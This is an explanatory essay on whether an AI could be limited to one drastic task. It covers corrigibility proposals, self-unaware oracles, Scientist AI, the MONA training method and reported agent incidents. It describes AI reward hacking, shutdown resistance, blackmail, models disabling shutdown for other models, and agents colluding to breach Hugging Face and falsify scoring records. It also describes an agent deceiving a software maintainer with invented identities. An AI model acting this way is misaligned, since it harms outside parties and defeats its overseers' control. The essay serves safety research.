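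Other recent work keeps the task but subordinates it to human control. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a small set of safety values above the reward for the task, and claims to prove that these values still win when the AI has learned them only approximately. The ranking would prevent a problem with weighted averages, where enough paperclips can outweigh any fixed penalty for losing human control. The paper's claim that its design is both corrigible and beneficial also assumes that people remain reasonably vigilant. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes a goal and constructs a version of it under which the AI accepts changes to the goal. The AI acts as if it could refuse a requested change without losing anything, so it has no reason to prevent the request, but it accepts the change when the request comes.

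None of this limits how large a task can be. An AI whose only aim is to remain correctable will do whatever its operators ask, so the limits come from them. That aim also conflicts somewhat with the act itself, because people can't correct what they can't reverse. A cautious version of the AI might keep asking for confirmation, and the operators would have to answer without fully understanding the plan. An AI that had learned mainly to empower its operators might instead favour ways of ending the acute risk period that left them with the most power over everyone else.

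*Corrigibility Transformation* warns that corrigibility also lets people change an AI's goal from a broadly beneficial one to one that serves a few private interests. It suggests commitments, regulation or oversight bodies to settle who may make changes and which ones. Anyone planning a pivotal act would need those rules in place beforehand, since afterwards nobody might be strong enough to impose them on the operators.

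## Can an AI that is not trained to bring about outcomes do the work instead?

Impact penalties, quantilizers and same-length preferences let an AI pursue a goal but restrict how it does so. Other designs don't give the AI a goal. An AI that only answers questions, or only takes steps that people already approve of, might have no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown. But a person or system still has to choose a plan for a pivotal act based on what the plan would achieve. If people combine an AI's outputs into such a plan, the danger depends a good deal on who or what makes that choice.

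### Tools and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) for overlooking what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He thought a far more capable AI could likewise calculate which action best served some purpose, show people the result and how it got there, and do nothing else.

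Yudkowsky replied that a driver can check a route at a glance, but a plan for something new would have countless consequences, and the tool would have to choose which ones to show. Choosing well would require knowing what people care about. If its designers told it to give users true beliefs about the plan, the tool would have a goal after all, one about the users' minds.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that agents would outcompete tools anyway. One reason he gave is commercial. For example, a tool that recommends share trades has to wait for a person to act, and an agent doesn't. The other reason is that an AI learns faster if it can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on, and choosing these things makes it a sort of agent.

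Some alignment researchers apply the second reason to invention. Claude Shannon invented the concept of information entropy in 1948. To invent something comparable, an AI would probably have to try many lines of thought, notice which ones were fruitful, and stop to learn whatever mathematics it needed. Developers would presumably train it by rewarding thoughts that led to progress, which is training on results even if the AI never acts outside its own computer.

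Branwen's commercial prediction has held up well, since the leading companies now compete to build agents. His claim about intelligence is harder to judge. Language models such as GPT-3 learned to classify text without being trained to, just by predicting text. But newer models that developers reward for correct results have made large gains in programming and scientific reasoning, as Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025) describes.

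Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed another arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought people could get superhuman abilities from many separate AI services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources. One service might design a component, another might test it, and a third might look for ways to misuse it. A common objection is that difficult work may not divide so neatly. An engineer who has trouble with a laser may need to understand the whole project to notice that the best solution is to change the software, or that the customer never needed such a precise laser.

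In a pivotal act assembled from services, whoever understands the whole project also chooses the plan. If a group of people chooses it, the services can do a lot of skilled work for them but can't give them a strategy that none of them would have thought of. If they use a planning service to find one, that service does the outcome-directed search.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

Steven Byrnes has described an oracle that doesn't model the effects of its own answers. When somebody asks a question, the oracle searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and outputs its best guess. It never predicts how its users would react to each possible answer, which it would have to do to manipulate them deliberately.

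One way to get such an oracle might be to build a predictor with no concept of itself. Byrnes imagines training a system to fill in missing pieces of data from the internet in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), which he calls preliminary brainstorming. If the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it won't conclude that it is that project. To cure cancer, its users would ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers a cure within ten years. The oracle might describe a university scientist who combines two therapies, and the users could then try that combination.

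The next question is harder because the newspapers are by then full of stories about the Mexican oracle. If the users ask about Alzheimer's disease, the least improbable scenario may be one in which that oracle finds the cure, so the system must predict what the oracle would say. If it wrongly predicted that the oracle would manipulate people, it would output a manipulative answer. Byrnes thinks this is extremely unlikely, but suggests asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle.

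Byrnes also worries about scenarios that leave out something important. The oracle might describe a treatment that ends cancer by starting a plague that kills everyone, but omit the plague as an irrelevant detail. He would check that the scenario's probability isn't outlandishly small and ask follow-up questions, such as how the treatment would affect people's lifespans. He expects the answers to be imperfect but not manipulative.

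Some commenters doubted that anyone could build this oracle. One agreed that it would probably solve the problem of unwanted agency, but said nobody knows how to make one, because a system can often predict the world better if it knows that it affects the world. Byrnes conceded that one of his three examples, an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, might be aware of itself.

Another commenter considered removing every trace of the AI's influence from its data, but was pessimistic about this, having done similar work at an advertising-data company. The company removed enough personal information to meet the European legal standard, but later found it could still narrow down a customer's identity to about three people. Byrnes would leave the AI's effects in the data and withhold any record of what the AI is computing, so that the AI couldn't connect the two. He sees this as a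 hardware and software security problem, but doesn't have a worked-out method.

Suppose somebody solved that problem and asked for the least improbable scenario in which people melt the world's GPUs within ten years, without help from AI. The query selects for that outcome by discarding every future in which the GPUs survive. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump does much the same with real futures. The oracle is much safer than the pump, because it only describes the future it finds, and people can read the description before acting. But the check on probability no longer helps, because any scenario in which people manage this without AI will be extremely improbable, and the least improbable one may involve a world war.

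### How a forecast can change the world without intent

An oracle can influence events even if it never considers its own influence. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing this month if its depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic. They will panic if a trusted oracle publishes a figure above 50%. Forecasts of 20% and 99% would therefore both be accurate. If the oracle learned from calm months, it will probably publish 20%. If it learned from months in which earlier forecasts had caused panics, it may publish 99%, and the bank will almost certainly fail even though nobody intended it to.

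Developers can make this worse by choosing between oracles according to how well they do after release. Suppose they use a common measure of error, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with a failure counting as 1 and survival as 0. The average errors are:

- for the oracle that publishes 20%: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- for the oracle that publishes 99%: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

The developers will keep the oracle that causes panics, because a ruined bank is easier to predict. In doing so, they select for outcomes, even though they only wanted accurate forecasts.

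*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) distinguishes several properties that might prevent this. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen in an imaginary world, usually one that its prediction can't influence. A consequence-blind oracle ignores the effects of its prediction. A myopic oracle considers only how its current prediction turns out, not how that prediction might affect others.

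These properties don't give the same protection. In the bank example, a myopic oracle could still choose 99%, because publishing that figure causes the panic that makes it true. A counterfactual oracle would publish 20%. But if depositors panicked at any figure above 10%, it would still publish 20%, which would set off a panic and be badly wrong about the real bank.

Selection can also happen without any developer comparing forecasts. A commenter on Byrnes's proposal imagined many groups running prediction projects, some of which happen to have biases that help them survive. After a few years, most of the remaining projects would have such biases. Byrnes had distinguished three kinds of self-preservation: by chance alone, by repeating whatever happened to work (as bacteria do through evolution), and by foresight. He put his oracle in the first category. He may be right about the oracle, but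 the people who fund and copy oracles could still select for the second kind.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has turned non-agentic prediction into a research programme. His 2025 paper with Cohen and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. A world model would generate theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine would answer questions by working out probabilities from those theories.

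The system should keep several theories in play instead of trusting the best one. In Bayesian terms, the probability that an action causes some harm is this sum over all the theories:

Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose an AI agent that runs a chemical plant wants to open a valve, and two theories fit the plant's records. On the first, which is 90% likely, opening the valve has a 0.1% chance of causing an explosion. On the second, which is 10% likely, the chance is 30%. The total is:

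0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309

If the operators accept a risk of at most 1%, they should keep the valve shut, even though they could open it if they relied only on the more likely theory.

Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for an agent. When the agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms, and the surrounding system blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it to help human scientists and to study how to build smarter AIs safely. They think it can design experiments too, because its probabilities can be used to choose the experiment that would best distinguish between theories.

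They acknowledge that predictions, such as election forecasts, can be self-fulfilling. Their main remedy is to ask the system about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything else. A second copy could also act as a guardrail on the first by withholding a forecast that would influence an election.

Scientist AI's designers claim that it would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, which more computing power should bring it closer to. An agent that gets better at maximising a slightly wrong reward may become more dangerous. But Bengio told the Guardian that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025). A guardrail for a pivotal act would therefore need to be about as capable as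 the AI that planned the act.

### LawZero's safety case

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding and more than a dozen researchers, to develop the idea. It planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (January 2026) quoted an interview in which Bengio said he was now very convinced that people could build AIs without hidden goals. He credited a new line of work rather than a single discovery.

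LawZero set out much of that work in July 2026. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument about a revised three-stage design. They state what the first stage must do but don't provide a finished algorithm for it, so the paper makes a case for building such a system but doesn't test one.

The first stage rewrites the training data. If somebody wrote that a drug is safe, the dataset records only that this person made that claim. Only things such as direct measurements and proofs count as facts. In the second stage, developers train a predictor to explain these records. For each claim, the predictor must consider the possibility that somebody made it because it is true. Users can then ask for the probability that the drug is safe, instead of asking what a person would say about it. For hard questions, a second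 component proposes intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof, and the predictor judges each of them.

In the third stage, ordinary program code decides whether to release an answer. It compares the logarithm of the odds of a specified harm if the answer is released with the same figure if it is withheld. For example, if releasing the answer raises the odds from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 100, that is a tenfold increase, and the code withholds the answer if the increase exceeds its limit.

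The main safety condition is that training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it depends on what happens after somebody uses the predictor. Developers train on a fixed dataset and may not pick the version that forecasts best after release. This rules out the process that favoured the panic-causing oracle. Later events can enter a new dataset for a later predictor, but only as ordinary observations. If there are several self-fulfilling forecasts, the code selects one by explicit criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, the code might publish 20% because the people who wrote it prefer banks to survive, in which case those people are openly steering the world.

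Bengio and colleagues then consider how likely this training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would carry more than a set level of risk even behind the guardrail. They prove a bound:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises the share at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million. (These figures are only an illustration.)

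They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many false assurances of safety that fit together, and random errors rarely do. They compare each predictor only with others that meet the objective about equally well, because training can find networks that are very rare among random ones, including networks that predict well. Danger then has to come from something training favours besides accuracy. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal about consequences.

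LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the chance of a dangerous system extremely small under clearly stated conditions. Most of the uncertainty is about whether those conditions hold. A predictor might learn to forecast inventions by running an internal search like an inventor's, and nobody knows how often such a search would affect other answers. The paper acknowledges that a hidden planner in the network's weights remains a concern, but argues that the planner would have to either appear in the system's explanations or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises.

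The proof also measures harm by what a good reasoner would conclude from the data, so the guardrail can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, hostile queries or the safety of any agent that people build around the predictor.

### Planning with an honest predictor

The last exclusion matters most for a pivotal act. Suppose the operators write a short program that generates ten million plans for melting the world's GPUs, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each plan is to succeed without killing anyone, and keeps the plan with the highest estimate. In the formula for outcome-directed search, the predictor supplies P(o | a), the operators supply u(o), and the program picks *a* on the operators' behalf. The predictor needn't prefer any outcome.

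Bengio and colleagues intend this separation. They want to put any agency the system needs in code that people can inspect, and to use the predictor as a check on it. This has advantages over a planner whose search happens inside a neural network. People can see how many plans the program considers and what it scores them on, and they can use the predictor to assess whether a plan would prevent them from changing their minds halfway through.

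But a search over many plans also finds the predictor's mistakes. Suppose one plan in a million would kill everyone but gets an excellent score from the predictor. Ten million plans would include about ten of these, and the program would rank them near the top. The mistakes could be accidental and unrelated to each other, so the theorem would not rule them out. The operators could consider fewer plans, but then they might not find one that worked.

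The guardrail may not solve this, and it could also block the act altogether. Even with an honest predictor, the result depends on what the operators count as harm. If they count the destruction of property, the code should block any plan for melting GPUs. If they count only human extinction, a drastic plan could pass, because withholding it may also look dangerous when a rival's AI might cause extinction.

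A person or program also has to propose the plans. A program that only recombines known techniques may never produce a plan that would work. If the program learns from experience which kinds of ideas score well, its developers have trained a planner on predicted outcomes, and the guarantee for the predictor doesn't cover that planner. According to Infobae, Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories still prefer autonomous agents and that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands.

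### Rewarding steps instead of results

A group at Google DeepMind has tested a way to train an AI that does act over several steps, without rewarding it for how things turn out. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to choose each action for the sake of this total:

reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

In the method of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the total is:

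reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer, a person or another AI, looks ahead and judges how useful each step will be later, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards for later steps influenced what the AI learned to do in earlier steps.

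In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for coverage. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of these tests it passed.

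The test-writing reward counted for a tenth as much as the programming reward. Suppose thorough and trivial tests are equally correct and each earn 0.1, and the model's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, thorough tests lead to a total reward of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial tests to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the model is pushed towards trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds earn 0.1, so the model gains nothing by making its own later work easier.

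The results matched this reasoning. Each method was tested in ten training runs. The models with ordinary training learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, such as tests that all had the same answer. They earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models earned less reward and wrote better programs.

In the second setting, a model summarised an imaginary application for a $5,000 loan, then used only the summary to decide whether to grant it. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Both methods soon reduced the penalty to less than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the models with ordinary training still scored higher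 than they could have without information about nationality.

The ordinary models had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary described her debts as very low compared with her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. In five training runs, changing the nationality this way greatly reduced the ordinary models' scores but made little difference to the MONA models, which did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the ordinary models still hid it. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

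The third setting was a gridworld in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the round when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, and MONA agents didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even when the approval was very noisy, the researchers could find a planning length that gave good performance without the hack.

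A fourth experiment was inconclusive. The researchers expected pairs of models with ordinary training to rig a series of auctions by taking turns to win at very low prices. The models sometimes tried this, for example by hinting that they wouldn't push hard in a round, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, which is also how they bid under MONA. So ordinary training doesn't always produce the hack, even when it would be profitable.

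The results are clear, and the comparisons are unusually clean. But both tasks for language models had only two steps, and the researchers designed them to invite cheating. The results don't show how well people could judge each step of a months-long project.

### The price of approval

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based their approval of a summary on how well a second, fixed model made the loan decision using it. The model in training soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the second model to the profitable answer, and nationality affected the decisions again. Developers might easily make this mistake, since testing a step seems more reliable than judging whether it looks sensible.

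The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model can write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The AI also has a reason to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough for people to evaluate, and always too small for any one step to do unacceptable damage. For a very capable AI, that might mean very small steps. They add that MONA only removes an incentive, so a model that acquired its own aims in some other way might still pursue them.

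MONA reduces performance because the overseer's foresight is limited. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move, because nobody would approve of it. The researchers prove that MONA can do at least as well as the expert whose judgement it uses, and that with ideal approval it would find the best possible strategy. But nobody has ideal approval for a pivotal act. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think the risks are still small enough for developers to find and fix reward hacking as it appears.

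If people used MONA to carry out a pivotal act, the overseer would choose the plan by approving each step that seems to bring the world closer to having no GPUs. The overseer could explain that choice, and the AI would contribute skill within each step. Like a quantilizer, the method suits work that people already understand. If the act needs a new invention that nobody understands, the overseer must either reject the crucial steps or trust the AI's claim that they will help.

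The overseers could ask a stronger AI to predict which steps will work. Farquhar and colleagues list this as an option, but warn that the predictor may predict that a hack will earn a high reward and recommend it without saying that it is a hack. An honest predictor, like the one LawZero wants to build, would help. But if it can predict much further ahead than the overseers can, they will be choosing steps because of outcomes they cannot foresee themselves.

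A project could also reintroduce selection by results without changing the training method. Suppose it trains a hundred AIs with MONA, gives each a practice task, and keeps the three that got furthest. No AI received a reward for an outcome, but the project has chosen its AIs by their outcomes. With only a hundred candidates, this selection is much weaker than millions of rounds of reinforcement learning, but it gets stronger each time the project trains new AIs on records of what the chosen ones did.

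## What do tests and incidents with current AI agents show?

Developers train today's leading AI agents partly by rewarding results, the practice that MONA replaces. An agent here is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its operators usually give it a bounded task and sometimes tell it which methods it may use. Tests and incidents since 2025 therefore give some evidence about whether people can limit a results-driven AI to one job.

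None of these agents could carry out a pivotal act, and most of the evidence comes from artificial tests. But these tests can show whether agents interfere with shutdown or seek extra access when that helps them complete an ordinary task, and what makes them stop.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether thirteen language models would allow a shutdown. As Thorstad describes the test, each model answered a series of questions and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

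Some models often resisted shutdown, so the researchers tried stricter instructions. One prompt told the model to allow the shutdown even if it hadn't finished its task, and to put this above every other instruction. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter wording mostly lowered the rates of resistance. But OpenAI's o3 still interfered with the shutdown in some runs, and the rate for xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%. Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

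A team at Google DeepMind thought the models might have misread their task. The team's paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, analyses the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in Palisade's set-up. The team concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish the questions, which it treated as its main goal. When the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting. A LessWrong post, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, describes a similar result in simple scenarios, where models always complied with shutdown if their instructions contained no conflicting goals.

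Ambiguity seems to explain Gemini's resistance well but not Grok 4's, because Grok 4 resisted even more often when the instruction left little room for doubt. Palisade's researchers suggested both ambiguity and a survival drive as possible causes, but said these couldn't be the whole explanation.

People on both sides attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to finish the task, and don't claim that the models wanted to survive for its own sake, so the two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. But a drive to finish the task is enough to raise the worry about limited AI, because even an AI with one bounded job has a reason to resist shutdown until the job is done. Gemini's behaviour before the clarification was a small example of this, and its behaviour afterwards is evidence that a clear instruction can sometimes override the drive.

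In other experiments, the models' behavior is harder to explain by an unfinished task. The same LessWrong post recounts tests by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which models used blackmail to avoid replacement. Some did so when they were threatened only with replacement and had no conflict over goals, and explicit safety warnings in the prompts didn't reliably prevent blackmail. In a study at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, models protected other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a friendly history with.

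Fortune also reports contrary evidence from a Google DeepMind team, which found that the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of achieving a goal. The team added that businesses almost never use such emphasis in their prompts. Dawn Song, a researcher on the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, replied that her team's prompts hadn't used it either. Both findings could be right, since a model that protects another model isn't preserving itself. It may have picked up a habit of helping other models from human writing or from training in teamwork. Such a habit mattered a good deal in the largest incident so far.

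### An impossible test at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main sources are OpenAI's August technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

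The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 computer security tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve data, called a flag, as proof of success. Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

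Many of the tasks had no honest solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that agents can't exploit 30% to 40% of the target programs through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for workarounds, and noticed that a shared service for installing software also let them leave notes. On 8 July one agent used it to ask for help. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

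Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get past that supposed check.

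Hundreds of agents worked on ways to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the records of their actions or tamper with the scoring. Agents about to run out of computing budget often volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the others useful information. Some volunteered after other agents had pressured them.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon about 700 agents had joined an attack on the company. They ran their own code on some of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

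### Why METR thinks the agents wanted to understand the scorer

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR thinks most were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. They could already calculate the flags, and many were very confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen answer would have been of little use. They were looking on Hugging Face for records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might contain clues about the scorer.

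METR also had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The categories could overlap:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunity turned up | 44 |
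| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to tell which motive was stronger. The model's estimates of each agent's primary motive are better evidence. The model classified about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The two motives may also overlap, since an agent could have wanted the records in order to learn about the scorer.

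Two-thirds of the agents showed interest in credentials or infrastructure that could serve many purposes. This resembles instrumental convergence, because agents with different tasks sought the same means. But it is a weak test of the general claim, because the agents ran on only two models and were all trying to pass the same benchmark.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 active on the message board when it began soon took part. One reasoned that the task was impossible and others were already attacking, so it should continue. But a few held back. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to join. Another took part but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would manipulate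 a real person.

No agent in METR's data tried to tell a human what was happening, and in about 1,300 transcripts METR found only between three and six agents that considered it. The agents put much more effort into deceiving the automated scorer than into deceiving people. In at least 96 transcripts, agents ran small, successful tests of a way to falsify the record of an agent's actions. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from human reviewers, but warned that its searches could have missed more sophisticated attempts.

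### How far to trust the reconstruction

METR had far more material than three people could read in six days, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR didn't catch them lying but doubted it would have noticed if they had. It could not query the other model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

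OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from a few exceptions it marks. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

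The agreed questions left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. METR has argued that a full investigation should answer both and that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The incident is also difficult to turn into a rate. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6% of them, and the 700 attackers at most 3.5%. But many of the agents that stayed off the board may have had solvable tasks or small budgets, or never found it. Among agents already on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. None of these percentages predicts how often an agent would leave its task in ordinary use.

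### AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the cyber abilities of leading models, and its figures are easier to interpret because it published the number of runs. AISI's *Incident Report* covers seven models that tried to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

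| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate was therefore about 8% overall, 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages suggest more precision than the data support. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that it had left online. The runs weren't independent, so repeating the exercise might produce very different rates. The clean record of the other five models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even if each of their 44 runs had a 5% chance of going wrong, all of them would go as intended about one time in ten.

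In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

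This differs from what METR found at OpenAI, where the deception was aimed almost entirely at a machine. But AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the situation was fictional. An agent that takes a maintainer for a character in a test has made a dangerous mistake, but its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew was real.

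AISI's test design contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, faulty prompts led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond it. AISI also hadn't told them to stay off the open internet or avoid manipulating people, because it thought models with alignment training wouldn't need to be told. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. No agent attacked AISI's systems or tried to break out of the test environment.

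### What changes the rate

Impossible tasks and persistence played a part in both incidents. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. This is a problem for using an AI to perform a pivotal act, which would be extremely hard and might look impossible for long stretches. The operators would need the AI to keep trying, and would have to rely on it to stay within its limits while the permitted methods were failing.

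OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it exactly and was rewarded. Another agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, which the website had no setting for. It gave itself control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that agents tried to probe systems outside their tasks more often as one of the training runs behind the research model went on.

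Ordinary training had a similar effect on a small scale in the MONA experiments. OpenAI's examples come from full-scale training, where nobody had designed the tasks to invite cheating. They support Yudkowsky's claim that training on results can teach an AI to treat its limits as obstacles. They also show developers a problem to fix. OpenAI says it has since expanded training against unsafe behaviour, and plans to stop or correct training runs when misconduct passes set thresholds. It has not yet published results showing how well this works.

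After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. Adding the system prompt and supporting software from the company's coding product could cut that rate by more than 99%. The system prompt includes instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models. But the size of the effect suggests that the models can recognise limits and often respect them when instructions make them prominent.

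Whether a hundredfold reduction is enough depends on how many agents are running and how much harm one can do. Applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would leave about seven. Those seven might never have found one another, and the attack might have failed. But a single agent found the credentials and started the breach. Operators might accept such a rate for office work and repair the damage, but for an irreversible act they would need to know that the remaining cases were harmless too.

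Monitoring is another safeguard. OpenAI says a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it tested. It also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These tests used a known incident in which the agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. An agent that tried to avoid human attention might be harder to catch.

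### From these agents to more capable ones

One of METR's investigators wrote about the Hugging Face incident for the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling it a major warning shot that might be the last. A reader of the post suggested a simple explanation, that a system trying very hard to finish its task finds it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. The two views are compatible, because an attack on another company can be a serious warning even if the agents' motive was ordinary.

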